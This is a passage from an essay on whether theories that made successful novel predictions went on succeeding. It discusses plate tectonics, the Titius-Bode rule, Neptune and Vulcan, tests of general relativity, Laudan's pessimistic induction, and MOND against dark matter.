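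The philosopher James Robert Brown objected in 1985 that van Fraassen's analogy fails for novel predictions. A novel prediction puts a theory in an unfamiliar environment, and most species would not survive a radical change of environment. Brown argued that scientific theories nevertheless pass such tests more often than would be expected by chance. The paper on coincidence replies that we would have to count the failures to know this, and that if Brown is right, scientific testing may favor theories that are empirically adequate. That is possible, but a theory that is right about everything observable will have passed the same tests as one that is right only about what scientists have observed so far. Tests can distinguish the two only when they involve a new kind of fact. Realists and non-realists therefore both have good reason to give more weight to novel successes that are unlike one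 another.

### Many scientists, many attempts

Syrjänen develops van Fraassen's explanation into an argument against relying on novel success. Scientists make many attempts to explain the same phenomena, and they borrow from one another. Eventually one of them hits on a real pattern in nature that she didn't use in building her theory. Syrjänen concludes that trial and error is enough to explain such a success, without assuming that the theory is true or the theorist reliable.

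His main example is continental movement. In 1962 the geologist Harry Hess proposed that slow currents in the Earth's mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, spread the seafloor apart at mid-ocean ridges and carry the continents along. The next year Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out a surprising consequence. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and new rock records its direction, so the seafloor should have magnetic stripes running parallel to the ridges. Surveys found the stripes, and nearly all geologists soon accepted that continents move. But according to the leading theory today, the plates of the Earth's surface move mainly because their cold edges sink and they slide away from the ridges, not because mantle currents carry them.

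Syrjänen lists about twenty other theories from the same controversy. Geologists proposed that the Earth was shrinking or expanding, that continents rose and sank, and that strips of land had once joined them. Hess himself had suggested several explanations of the ocean ridges, including that the Atlantic ridge was an old range of folded mountains. He regarded wrong hypotheses as steps toward better ones.

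One might reply that an unlikely success becomes likely only with a huge number of attempts. Barnes, who discusses coin callers in a large crowd, thinks too few scientists usually work on any one problem for this to happen. Syrjänen answers that theorists aren't like coin callers because each attempt builds on earlier ones, so a few may be enough. He also thinks that how surprising a prediction seems is partly an accident. Harold Jeffreys fiercely opposed the idea that continents move. If he had supported it, the stripes would have surprised people less, but his support wouldn't have affected whether Hess's mantle currents existed.

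The reply about coin callers is fair, but it weakens Syrjänen's conclusion. If geologists learn from each failure and keep the ideas that worked, they are better than chance at finding real patterns, and a success is some evidence that they have found one. The riskiness of a prediction also depends on more than scientists' opinions. Parallel magnetic stripes on the seafloor are a very specific prediction, and a theory in which the seafloor never moves gives no obvious reason to expect them.

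He also claims that we should expect novel success to be negatively correlated with truth, because false theories far outnumber true ones and so most successes will come from false theories. The premise may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with a base rate of 1%, 84% of the successful theories are false, yet success raises the probability of truth from 1% to 16%. A negative correlation would require true theories to succeed at a lower rate than false ones.

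Hess's case is more encouraging evidence about further success than Syrjänen makes it sound. Scientists have since used a submersible to observe a place where the seafloor is spreading, and satellite navigation systems have to correct for the movement of the continents. The part of the theory that held up was the one Vine and Matthews had used to predict the stripes. Their prediction depended on the seafloor spreading, but not on what caused it to spread.

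### Using what has worked

Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, offers a rule for deciding which part of a method deserves credit. For example, a pupil weighs a dumbbell all day and gets three pounds every time. The method "predict three pounds until 11 p.m. and nine pounds after that" has a perfect record until 11 p.m., but the part about nine pounds hasn't affected any prediction so far. Huegerich therefore credits the simpler method without it. By the same rule, the prediction of the magnetic stripes counts in favor of seafloor spreading but not mantle currents. Syrjänen anticipates something like this reply, and says that a realist who gives up every unobservable mechanism that a prediction didn't need will have little left to defend. That objection matters to realists, but not to someone who only wants reliable forecasts.

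Huegerich then argues that we should keep using a method that has worked, without first showing that it is probably true or even probably reliable. If there is a reliable way of making predictions of a certain kind, it must be among the methods that have succeeded so far. If there isn't, we lose nothing by using one of those methods. So an engineer should design a bridge with Newtonian physics rather than astrology, because only physics has a record of getting such predictions right.

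This is a good reason to act on physics rather than astrology, but it doesn't establish how confident the engineer should be. Huegerich accepts that thousands of successes don't in themselves justify using a method any more than a few do, as long as no equally successful rival gives different predictions. A larger number helps only by eliminating rivals. That may be acceptable when we have to pick some method. But when we could also build a stronger bridge, or not build one, we need to know how likely the method is to fail, and the argument doesn't help us estimate that.

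### Fruitful theories

Philosophers and scientists also praise theories for being fertile, or fruitful. Sometimes this just means that a theory covers many subjects. In the sense discussed in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?* (Nolan 1999), a theory is fertile if scientists can develop it into versions that explain new phenomena, remove anomalies or unify things that had seemed unrelated. It isn't obvious why this is a merit, since a theory that needs a lot of development has a lot wrong with it. Nolan compares such praise to a school report that says "Could do better". The historian Thomas Kuhn suggested that scientists like fertile theories because they provide plenty of work, but that is no reason to trust the theories.

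Nolan adopts the philosopher Ernan McMullin's distinction between a theory's untested fertility, which is its promise, and its proven fertility, which is its record of successful development. Nolan argues that untested fertility, like a lottery ticket, is valuable only because of the prize it might bring. The prize here is a later version of the theory with other virtues, such as more accuracy or a wider range.

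Proven fertility can't be valuable for that reason, because it lies in the past. McMullin nevertheless thought that a record of development helps to confirm a theory. If the third version of an old theory and a brand-new rival fit all the present evidence equally well and were equally simple, McMullin would prefer the old one. Nolan explains this preference by pointing to the general claim that all three versions share, such as the claim that gases consist of atoms or molecules. John Dalton's atomic theory of gases was wrong in its details, but it already made that general claim, so the successes of later versions were new evidence for the claim. The rival's general claim appeared only after that evidence was in.

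On this account, proven fertility matters only if novel success does, so it can't be a separate reason to expect a theory with novel successes to have more of them. It also doesn't favor realism, as McMullin had hoped it would, because someone who doubts that atoms exist can still accept that the atomic theory's record makes its observable predictions more trustworthy.

Nolan's explanation works only if the revised versions of a theory make correct predictions of their own, which is what Lakatos required of an empirically progressive research programme. Ptolemy's followers could also develop their system, by adjusting its epicycles whenever the planets departed from its predictions. If scientists can revise a theory to fit any result, its general claim is sure to survive, so its survival is no evidence for it.

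Even then, the next success may come from a version of the theory that doesn't exist yet. This suits a young scientist choosing what to work on, since she can help write that version, but an engineer has to use the current one. Dalton's atomic theory was an excellent choice for the scientist, but anyone relying on its details would often have got wrong answers. Nolan points out that the phlogiston theory and the mechanics of the ether were also fairly fertile in their day.

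## Have theories with novel successes gone on succeeding?

Another way to approach the question is to take theories that have had a novel success and follow them forward. One of the simplest is a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which Johann Titius stated in 1766 and the astronomer Johann Bode publicized from 1772. With the Earth's distance as the unit, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

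where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 by itself. The rule fitted the six known planets fairly well, as long as one left n = 3 empty. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next place beyond Saturn. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, who was compiling a star catalogue, found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly in the empty place.

| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual average distance |
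|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The first two successes were fairly impressive. Each planet known before 1781 was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the next one inward. If the next planet beyond Saturn could equally well have been anywhere in that range, it had about a 4% chance of coming as close to the rule's figure as Uranus does. A similar estimate for Ceres gives less than 2%, though Piazzi was partly lucky, since asteroids fill a broad belt. If he had found Vesta first, at 2.36 AU, the match would have been poor. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, a theory with two independent successes had a 76% chance of a third. The rule's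 third test was Neptune, whose distance it overestimated by 29%.

A single miss doesn't prove that 76% was the wrong figure, but astronomers already had reasons to trust the rule less than that. Nobody knew of any reason for the distances to roughly double. Anyone could also have predicted both successes by continuing the series of numbers, without knowing how planets form. They were the same kind of fact that Titius had fitted the rule to, so they fail Alai's requirement of unlikeness.

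### Neptune, Vulcan and Pluto

The rule was useful once more before it failed. Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams both tried to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, starting from an assumed distance close to the one the rule gave. Le Verrier then wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin observatory, asking him to look for the planet. Galle found it the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

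Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but got its orbit wrong. His planet had an average distance from the Sun of 36.2 astronomical units, according to *Legacy and Refinements*, and Neptune's is 30.1. A planet's period in years is this distance to the power 1.5, so his planet would have taken 218 years to orbit the Sun, whereas Neptune takes 165. The predicted and actual positions would drift apart by half a degree a year on average, though more slowly at first. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a happy accident. That seems too harsh, because Uranus had passed Neptune in the early 1820s, and Neptune's pull on it at that time showed fairly well which way to look. But anyone who had trusted Le Verrier's orbit for another century would have searched the wrong part of the sky. Astronomers kept Newton's law and recalculated the orbit.

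They also kept using the method, which was to explain an odd motion by an unseen body. Four famous attempts turned out as follows.

| Odd motion | Proposed body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus strays from its path | Neptune | Galle found it in 1846 |
| The star Sirius wobbles | A faint companion, proposed in 1844 | Alvan Graham Clark saw it in 1862 |
| Mercury's perihelion shifts too fast | Vulcan | It does not exist |
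| Uranus still seems to stray slightly | "Planet X" | Pluto turned up in 1930 but was far too light |

Vulcan seemed at first to be a success. In December 1859 a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault told Le Verrier that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him, calculated an orbit of just under 20 days, and announced the planet. But he estimated its mass at only about a seventeenth of Mercury's, too little to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit without other bodies. Two astronomers reported seeing Vulcan during an eclipse in 1878, but their positions disagreed, and photographs of later eclipses showed no sign of it.

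Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of the positions Percival Lowell had predicted for a new planet, but this was a coincidence, and it took almost fifty years to be sure. Lowell had predicted a planet of nearly seven times the Earth's mass. The discovery looked like a repeat of Neptune's until 1978, when astronomers discovered Pluto's moon and could work out Pluto's mass, which is about 1/3,000 of Lowell's figure. The remaining oddities in Uranus's motion disappeared once the Voyager 2 spacecraft had provided a better mass for Neptune.

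The success with Neptune gave astronomers a good reason to look for Vulcan. They could not have known that Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the Sun. Even there, the law accounts for most of the shift in Mercury's perihelion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports that Newton's theory explains 531 arcseconds of the shift per century and leaves only 43 unexplained.

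### General relativity after 1919

For forty years after the 1919 eclipse, physicists had few good ways to test general relativity. One early test shows how an apparent success can mislead. The theory implies that light loses energy as it moves away from a heavy body, which shifts it towards the red. In 1925 Walter Adams measured this shift in the companion of Sirius and got about 20 kilometres per second, as Eddington had predicted. The true value is about 80. Eddington had used the wrong size for the companion, and Adams had probably measured stray light from Sirius itself.

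Better instruments arrived from about 1960, and the theory has passed a long series of tests since then.

| When | What physicists observed | Agreement with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1965 | Gamma rays lose energy climbing a tower at Harvard | Within 10% at first, later 1% |
| 1968–2003 | Radio signals take longer when they pass near the Sun | Within 20% at first, later about 0.002% |
| From 1974 | Two neutron stars spiral together as they give off gravitational waves | Within about 0.2% |
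| 2011 | Gyroscopes in orbit tilt because the Earth curves space-time and drags it round | Within 0.3% for the curving and 19% for the dragging |
| 2015 | Detectors pick up gravitational waves from two colliding black holes | No discrepancy found |
| 2017 | Gravitational waves and gamma rays from one collision arrive 1.7 seconds apart, after about 130 million years | Same speed to about one part in 10¹⁵ |
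| 2021 | The orbit of a pair of pulsars shrinks | Within about 0.013% |

In January 2025 the LIGO detectors recorded the clearest gravitational-wave signal up to then, from the merger of two black holes that each had a little over 30 times the Sun's mass. Stephen Hawking had deduced from general relativity in 1971 that the total surface area of black holes can never shrink. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA teams reported in September 2025 that the merger had increased the total area from about 240,000 to about 400,000 square kilometres. In early 2026 they reported that the main vibration of the newly merged black hole had a frequency within a few percent of the value general relativity predicts.

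These tests also cover a huge range of conditions. A common measure of the strength of gravity is GM/(rc²), where M is the mass of the attracting body and r the distance from its center. At Mercury's distance from the Sun this is about one part in 40 million, and for two black holes about to merge it is more than a tenth. (The tests are not equally demanding. The Harvard result, for example, follows from any theory in which gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.)

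In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun is flattened enough to account for about 3 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which would have made Einstein's figure about 3 too high. Einstein's theory could not be adjusted to fit, a rigidity Jeffreys had complained of, but a rival theory that Dicke had helped to devise had an adjustable constant that could absorb the difference. Later measurements showed that the Sun is much rounder than Dicke and Goldenberg had reported, and tests with radio signals showed that the rival theory could fit the evidence only if its predictions were almost the same as Einstein's.

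### Laudan's list

General relativity is a favorable example, but Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, the ether, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. He claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose central entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities we think don't exist.

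Philosophers call the argument based on such cases the pessimistic induction. In its simplest form, the argument is that our successful theories are probably false, because so many earlier successful ones were. Psillos reads Laudan as making a subtler argument. If today's theories are true, the old ones were false, since they contradict today's. But the old ones were successful, so success is a poor sign of truth, and realists lose their reason for believing today's theories.

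Laudan also points to failures by theories that were on the right track. Most chemists in the eighteenth century gave up on atoms because atomic theories explained so little. The theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, while geological theories that denied it did well.

Laudan's list is weaker evidence about novel success than about success in general. He counts a theory as successful if it worked in a variety of explanations, led to some confirmed predictions and had a broad scope. The humoral theory meets that standard, though it is hard to name a surprising fact that it correctly predicted. The ether is a much better case because Fresnel's theory led to the prediction of the bright spot, which Laudan considers a clear empirical success.

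A second difficulty, for someone who cares about predictions, is that Laudan counts a theory as a failure if its central entities don't exist, even if its predictions still hold. Fresnel's wave theory of light assumed an ether. Physicists have since dropped the ether but still use his calculations, so an engineer designing a lens in 1830 could have relied on his theory for the rest of her life.

Later critics of realism have looked for cases with more impressive predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Timothy Lyons's list of thirteen and Peter Vickers's list of twenty. Vickers's list includes the Titius-Bode rule and Immanuel Velikovsky's claim that Venus had shot out of Jupiter in historical times, which led him to correctly expect that Venus would be hot.

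Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which is on both lists, is a more serious case. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. He argued that some puzzling lines in the spectra of stars came from helium atoms that had lost one electron, and that their frequencies should be four times those of the matching hydrogen lines. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr then allowed for the slight motion of the nucleus, using the known masses, and got 4.00163. Few theories have had a more striking success, but this one failed on the next simplest atom, ordinary helium with both its electrons. Physicists replaced it in the mid-1920s.

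### Which parts did the work?

Psillos's answer to Laudan is that a success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it, and that later theories have kept those parts. His best-known example is the caloric theory. Newton had derived a formula for the speed of sound that gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but sound really travels at about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference by pointing out that a sound wave squeezes the air so quickly that the air warms up. On the caloric theory, this happens because squeezing forces hidden caloric out into the open. The corrected formula is

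speed = √(γ × pressure / density)

where γ, about 1.4 for air, is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. The square root of 1.4 is 1.18, and 280 × 1.18 is about 331. Laplace knew the right answer in advance, but γ comes from separate experiments, so the match is use-novel.

Psillos argues that the derivation doesn't need caloric, only the claim that air warms when it is compressed too fast for the heat to escape, which modern thermodynamics has kept. Hasok Chang disagrees, arguing that the supposed properties of caloric, such as its parts repelling one another, were central to the explanations that made the theory successful. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, side more with Psillos, finding substantial structural continuity between the caloric theory and the kinetic theory that replaced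 it.

Some philosophers have concluded that history can't settle this dispute. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks it can, by checking each side's account of what the chemists Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier said about whether heat is a substance, called caloric. That would show how firmly they believed in caloric. In a joint work of the 1780s, Laplace and Lavoisier declined to choose between caloric and the rival view that heat is motion. But Laplace's formula does not depend on caloric, and that matters more for judging reliability than what the chemists believed.

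The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a more worrying objection, that realists credit an old theory's successes to whichever of its parts agree with present science. That would guarantee that the parts they credit are the ones that survived. Psillos replies that one can often identify the parts responsible for a theory's successes without knowing which parts later science kept. For example, Einstein knew that Newton's law of attraction was responsible for the successes of Newton's theory, so he made sure to recover it as an approximation.

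This is a good reply in Einstein's case, but scientists have not always been able to tell which parts of a theory are dispensable. Laudan reports that James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. If Maxwell couldn't tell that the ether was dispensable, an engineer in 1870 had little hope. So selective realism may be right about past theories but give little help with present ones.

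### Kepler and Ptolemy

Psillos also needs a test for which parts of a theory are essential. He proposed that a hypothesis is essential to a prediction if the prediction doesn't follow without it and no other reasonable hypothesis could replace it. Lyons objects that a hypothesis can contribute to a prediction whether or not a substitute was available. He would credit the hypotheses the scientist actually used, and then point to cases in which they were false. He looks for new cases of this kind in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*.

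One of his cases is Johannes Kepler's early cosmology. In a 1596 book, Kepler explained the number and spacing of the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their spheres. According to Diagonal Argument's *Kepler’s Physics* (2025), the book already implied that forces from the Sun drive the planets round, an idea Kepler later worked out fully. In 1609 he inferred that the Sun must be spinning and sweeping the planets along with it. Within a few years, astronomers saw sunspots moving across the Sun's face.

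The Sun does spin, but it doesn't push the planets, which need no push to keep moving. Kepler's later predictions from the same ideas were poor. He guessed that the Sun turns once in about three days, but it takes about 25. His model of five solids allowed only six planets, so the discovery of Uranus, a seventh, refuted it.

Vickers suggests that in such cases, if a false hypothesis produced a prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough, realists need to believe only the weaker claim. Alai (2021) defends a similar rule in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, arguing that an explanation should assume no more than it needs.

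With Kepler, a better answer is that predicting the Sun's rotation wasn't very risky. He already believed that the Earth spins, so it was a small step to suppose that the Sun does too, and even a guess at the direction would have had a one-in-two chance of being right. The weaker claim might be that the Sun's rotation and the planets' motion are connected, which is true because both come from the spinning cloud of gas that formed the Solar System. But that claim takes the Sun's rotation for granted, and the rotation is what Kepler was trying to predict.

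Lyons also uses the prediction of Neptune, because it rested on false assumptions. Vickers's rule works better here. Le Verrier's planet was farther away than Neptune and about twice as heavy, but his claims imply that there is a large body beyond Uranus in a certain direction, which was all Galle needed to find it. This weaker claim is much less useful for later predictions, because it implies nothing about where the planet will be in 1946. Realists can nearly always find something true in a successful theory by weakening its claims enough, but each time they do this, they lose some of the forecasts that made the theory worth having.

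Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, added Ptolemy's astronomy to this debate as a new case. In his system, Mars moves on an epicycle, a circle whose center moves on a larger circle around the Earth. This implies that Mars is nearest to us, and so brightest, while it is moving backwards, which is correct even though neither circle exists. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, compared Ptolemy's system with Kepler's to test the claim that Ptolemy's success with Mars must come from something that Kepler kept.

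A realist can point to one part of Ptolemy's theory that survived, the relative motion of the Earth and Mars, which he had nearly right. His epicycle for Mars is really the Earth's own orbit, seen from the Earth. He made its radius 39.5 units and that of the larger circle 60, a ratio of 0.658, and the Earth's distance from the Sun divided by that of Mars is 0.656. Sakellariou (2009), in *From Kepler to Newton a case of the divide et impera move*, describes a similar case in the next change of theory, when Newton kept Kepler's laws as approximations.

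If only a ratio survives, this is close to structural realism, the view that successful theories are right only about mathematical relations. Vickers worries that his own rule leads there, and the worry is serious for someone who wants to know what the world is made of. For prediction, the structure is enough as long as the new question depends on it. Ptolemy's ratio gives the direction of Mars very well, but it doesn't help with the phases of Venus. He placed Venus always between us and the Sun, where we could never see it nearly full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it does become nearly full.

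### Failing outright and failing at the edges

The theories in these examples failed in different ways. The Vulcan hypothesis failed completely and isn't useful for any part of the sky or any period of time. Newton's theory of gravity is also false, but Laudan himself counts it as still highly successful over a broad range. Bohr's theory still gives good energies for an atom with one electron. Calling all three "refuted" is correct but leaves out what a user most needs to know, which is whether and where each theory still works.

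A theory that fails only outside a certain range can be as good as a true one for someone who stays within that range, but it is hard to know where the range ends. Physicists can now use GM/(rc²) to estimate the error in Newton's theory before they start a calculation, and the error grows gradually. Earth's perihelion shifts by only about 4 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. But that estimate comes from Einstein's theory. In 1850 the best available guide was the range of conditions in which Newton's theory had already worked, and Mercury lay just outside it.

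The Titius-Bode rule failed with less warning. Its error was 2% for Uranus and 29% for Neptune. In 1846 the same people used both the rule and Newton's law. They would have been justified in trusting the law more, because it had already succeeded with comets, tides, the shape of the Earth and double stars, while the rule had succeeded only with distances from the Sun.

General relativity probably has limits too. Its equations give infinite densities at the center of a black hole, and nobody has fully combined it with quantum theory. Most physicists expect a better theory to replace it and to match its predictions wherever they have passed precise tests. If so, general relativity would join Laudan's list, but its users would lose nothing they now rely on.

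### Have today's theories earned more trust?

Some realists answer Laudan by saying that past theories are a poor guide to present ones. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, argues that today's best theories have had far more success than any of the rejected theories did. His examples include evolution, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table and the claim that all organisms consist of cells.

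Part of his evidence is the growth of science. The number of papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for at least three centuries. With a doubling time of 20 years, there were about 30 times as many scientists in 2000 as in 1900, and about 1,000 times as many as in 1800. About 90% of all research has taken place since the Second World War, but most of Laudan's examples come from before it.

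More research doesn't always produce more successful theories. Fahrbach admits that a field may have plenty of data and no good theory, as in much of economics, or may spread its data over many small theories, as in psychology. Scientists also rarely set out to test a theory they have already accepted, but Fahrbach argues that they still test it in the course of other work. For example, chemists had registered about 75 million substances by 2013, and each new one could have conflicted with the periodic table.

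Most such tests are easy to pass, but a false theory is unlikely to pass a large number of independent ones. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 tests, it has only about one chance in 38,000 of passing them all. But tests of the same kind are not independent, so Fahrbach is right to put a lot of weight on variety. The evidence for evolution comes from fossils, DNA, embryos, anatomy and the distribution of species, and a false theory would be unlikely to fit all of these. Nearly all of this evidence is also use-novel, because scientists gathered it long after the theory was in place.

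Brad Wray objects that a realist in 1890 or 1950 could have made the same argument. Science had grown then too, and the latest theories were the best so far, yet many of them were later rejected. Fahrbach answers that the rejected theories had only moderate success, so we can infer little from their failures about theories with far more. The philosopher Florian Müller doubts that success has grown as fast as the amount of research, since basic results take less work than later refinements.

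Fahrbach's argument is persuasive about germs and cells, where it is hard to imagine scientists changing their minds. But he leaves out fundamental physics, partly because quantum theory and special relativity have both made extremely precise predictions and, he says, contradict each other. This also excludes the hardest case against him, Newton's theory of gravity, which had enormous, varied and precise success by 1850 and turned out to be false, although its success continued. His argument therefore supports further success better than it supports truth, and it supports both best for claims that don't go far beyond what scientists can check.

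### Why these cases don't give a rate

The theories in these examples can't be used to estimate how often one novel success led to another, because the examples aren't a representative sample. Vickers compiled his list of twenty by looking for false theories with striking successes. Those twenty would be half of all theories with successes that good if scientists have produced 40, but only 1% if they have produced 2,000, and nobody knows the total. Textbooks have the opposite bias, because they mostly leave out failures.

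The answer would also depend on how one counts theories, as Magnus and Callender warned. Newton's theory could count as a single failure, or as thousands of successes with one small exception. Counting each proposed unseen body separately gives two hits and two misses in the table above, but the table includes those four because they are famous.

Some theories haven't had time to fail. The Titius-Bode rule lasted 74 years, from Bode's publication to the discovery of Neptune, and Newton's law of gravitation lasted 172 years, from the *Principia* to Le Verrier's result on Mercury. If theories often take that long to fail, most of those from the past fifty years will look sound even if they are flawed.

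The examples also lack a comparison group. A historian who wanted to learn whether prediction is a better sign than accommodation would also have to follow theories that had merely fitted the known facts, over the same period and through equally hard tests. Seeliger's theory of matter near the Sun is one of these, and it failed. But the historian could easily find others that lasted, and could make either group look better by choosing which theories to include. To prevent this, she would have to decide how to select the theories, and what to count as a later success, before finding out how they fared.

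## What if rival theories both have novel successes? Dark matter and modified gravity

Astronomers today face a choice much like the one Mercury's orbit presented in the nineteenth century. Galaxies don't move as the accepted laws and the visible matter imply, so either there is matter that nobody has seen or the laws need changing. Both answers have correctly predicted new facts, but both have also had failures.

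### Galaxies that spin too fast

Planets farther from the Sun move more slowly. Neptune, at 30 times the Earth's distance, moves at less than a fifth of the Earth's speed. Most of a spiral galaxy's light comes from its inner parts, so if the mass is where the light is, stars and gas farther out should also move more slowly. In the 1970s astronomers found that their speeds level off instead.

The standard cosmological model keeps the accepted laws of gravity and adds dark matter, an unknown substance that gives off no light. Each galaxy sits in a large halo of it, whose gravity keeps the outer stars moving fast. In this model, about 85% of all matter is dark.

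Milgrom (1983), in *A Modification of the Newtonian Dynamics as a Possible Alternative*, proposed changing the law of motion, or perhaps only the law of gravity, where accelerations are extremely small. His proposal is called MOND, for modified Newtonian dynamics. The dividing line is an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second per second, roughly an 80-billionth of that of a falling apple. Far above a₀, Newton's laws hold. Far below it, the acceleration is

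a = √(g × a₀)

where g is the acceleration that Newton's law gives. At a distance r from a mass M, g is GM/r². A star circling at speed V has an acceleration of V²/r, so

V²/r = √(GM × a₀) / r, and therefore V⁴ = GM × a₀

The distance cancels out, so the speed levels off. The mass is also proportional to the fourth power of the speed, so a galaxy that rotates twice as fast as another has 16 times the mass. A galaxy with an outer speed of 200 kilometres per second should have about 100 billion times the Sun's mass.

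Milgrom chose the formula to make the speeds level off, so this was an accommodation. Astronomers also had to set a₀, a free parameter, from galaxy data. They already knew that brighter galaxies rotate faster, though estimates of the power ranged from 2.5 to 5.

### Faint galaxies

Milgrom's riskier predictions concerned galaxies whose stars are thinly spread, which makes them faint for their size. In 1983 astronomers knew almost nothing about how these galaxies rotate, and many doubted that they existed. Under Newton's laws, spreading the same mass over four times the radius should halve the rotation speed. Milgrom predicted that these galaxies would instead obey the same relation between mass and rotation speed as denser ones, and that their speeds would rise more slowly with distance from the center.

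Observers confirmed the first prediction in the mid-1990s, and McGaugh and de Blok, in *Testing the Hypothesis of Modified Dynamics with Low Surface Brightness Galaxies*, found that MOND accurately described their sample. Uncertainty in the measurements left some room to adjust the fit. For one galaxy, the formula left no mass for the stars unless the galaxy was tilted at 34 degrees instead of 35, a difference too small to measure.

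Later data made the pattern clearer. *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Rotationally Supported Galaxies* (2016) compares the acceleration that visible matter should cause with the acceleration observed in 153 galaxies, and a single curve connects the two. In *The underlying radial acceleration relation*, Desmond (2023) estimated that the remaining scatter around this curve is only about 8% after allowing for measurement errors.

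McGaugh (2020), in *Predictions and Outcomes for the Dynamics of Rotating Galaxies*, identifies which of MOND's predictions came before the data. He includes the behavior of faint galaxies but not the level speeds. He also reports that the simplest dark matter models would have led astronomers to expect mass to vary as the third power of speed, and more realistic ones as a power of about 3.4. Theorists can get a power of 4 by tuning a model, but this tends to spoil its agreement with other facts, such as the sizes of galaxies. McGaugh is sympathetic to MOND, but its critics largely accept this part of its record.

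### Galaxy clusters

Milgrom also concluded, in a companion paper, *A Modification of the Newtonian Dynamics*, that clusters of galaxies need no large amount of hidden mass, but this turned out to be wrong. In *MOND vs. dark matter in the light of historical parallels* (2019), he accepts that under his theory clusters still need 1.5 to 2 times the mass astronomers can see, compared with 5 to 10 times under Newton's laws. The shortfall appears in nearly all rich clusters, so a few bad measurements can't explain it. Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, puts the missing mass at about half the mass of a cluster's gas.

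The Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that have passed through each other, gives a clue to what the missing mass is. The clusters' gas collided and fell behind while the galaxies kept going, and the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass stayed with the galaxies. *On the residual missing mass of the Bullet Cluster* (2026) uses new James Webb Space Telescope data to show that, under MOND, the cluster is missing as much mass as others of its size, and that this missing mass is centered on the galaxies.

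So MOND needs some unseen matter after all. It might be ordinary matter, such as dense clouds of cold gas. Finding such clouds would be a success like the discovery of Neptune, but so far, like the hypothetical planet Vulcan, they haven't been found.

### McGaugh's forecast

The cosmic microwave background is light released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. It is slightly warmer in some directions than others because sound waves were passing through the hot gas at the time. A graph of the strength of these variations against their size on the sky has a series of peaks.

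Gravity pulled the gas together in each wave, and the pressure of light pushed it apart again. The first and third peaks come from waves caught at their most compressed, and the second from waves caught at their most spread out. Ordinary matter weighs the gas down, which strengthens the compressions and weakens the rebounds, lowering the second peak compared with the first. Light doesn't push on dark matter, whose gravity keeps driving the waves and makes the later peaks higher than they would be without it.

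In *Distinguishing Between CDM and MOND* (1999), McGaugh predicted the heights of the peaks before anyone had measured the second. MOND had no satisfactory relativistic version, so he could not calculate directly what it implied about the early universe. He assumed that a₀ has never changed, in which case early accelerations were too large for MOND to matter, and did the standard calculation without dark matter.

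| | First peak divided by second | Second peak divided by third |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with dark matter | 1.5 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Forecast without dark matter | About 2.4 | About 1.9 |
| Measured | 2.34 ± 0.09 (2003) | About 1 (later data) |

The first good data came in 2000 from the balloon experiment BOOMERanG, and the second peak was surprisingly small. McGaugh argued in *BOOMERanG Data Suggest a Purely Baryonic Universe* that one should expect this if all matter is ordinary ("baryonic"). In 2003 the WMAP satellite measured the ratio as 2.34. McGaugh reckoned that the standard model could reasonably have given at most 2.06 beforehand, about three standard errors too low.

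Cosmologists kept dark matter and raised their estimate of ordinary matter by nearly a fifth. This was an accommodation, but it also had a testable consequence. In McGaugh's own calculations with dark matter, the second peak's lead over the third shrinks from 56% to 10% as the amount of ordinary matter triples. More ordinary matter therefore meant a higher third peak relative to the second. Nobody had yet measured the third peak well.

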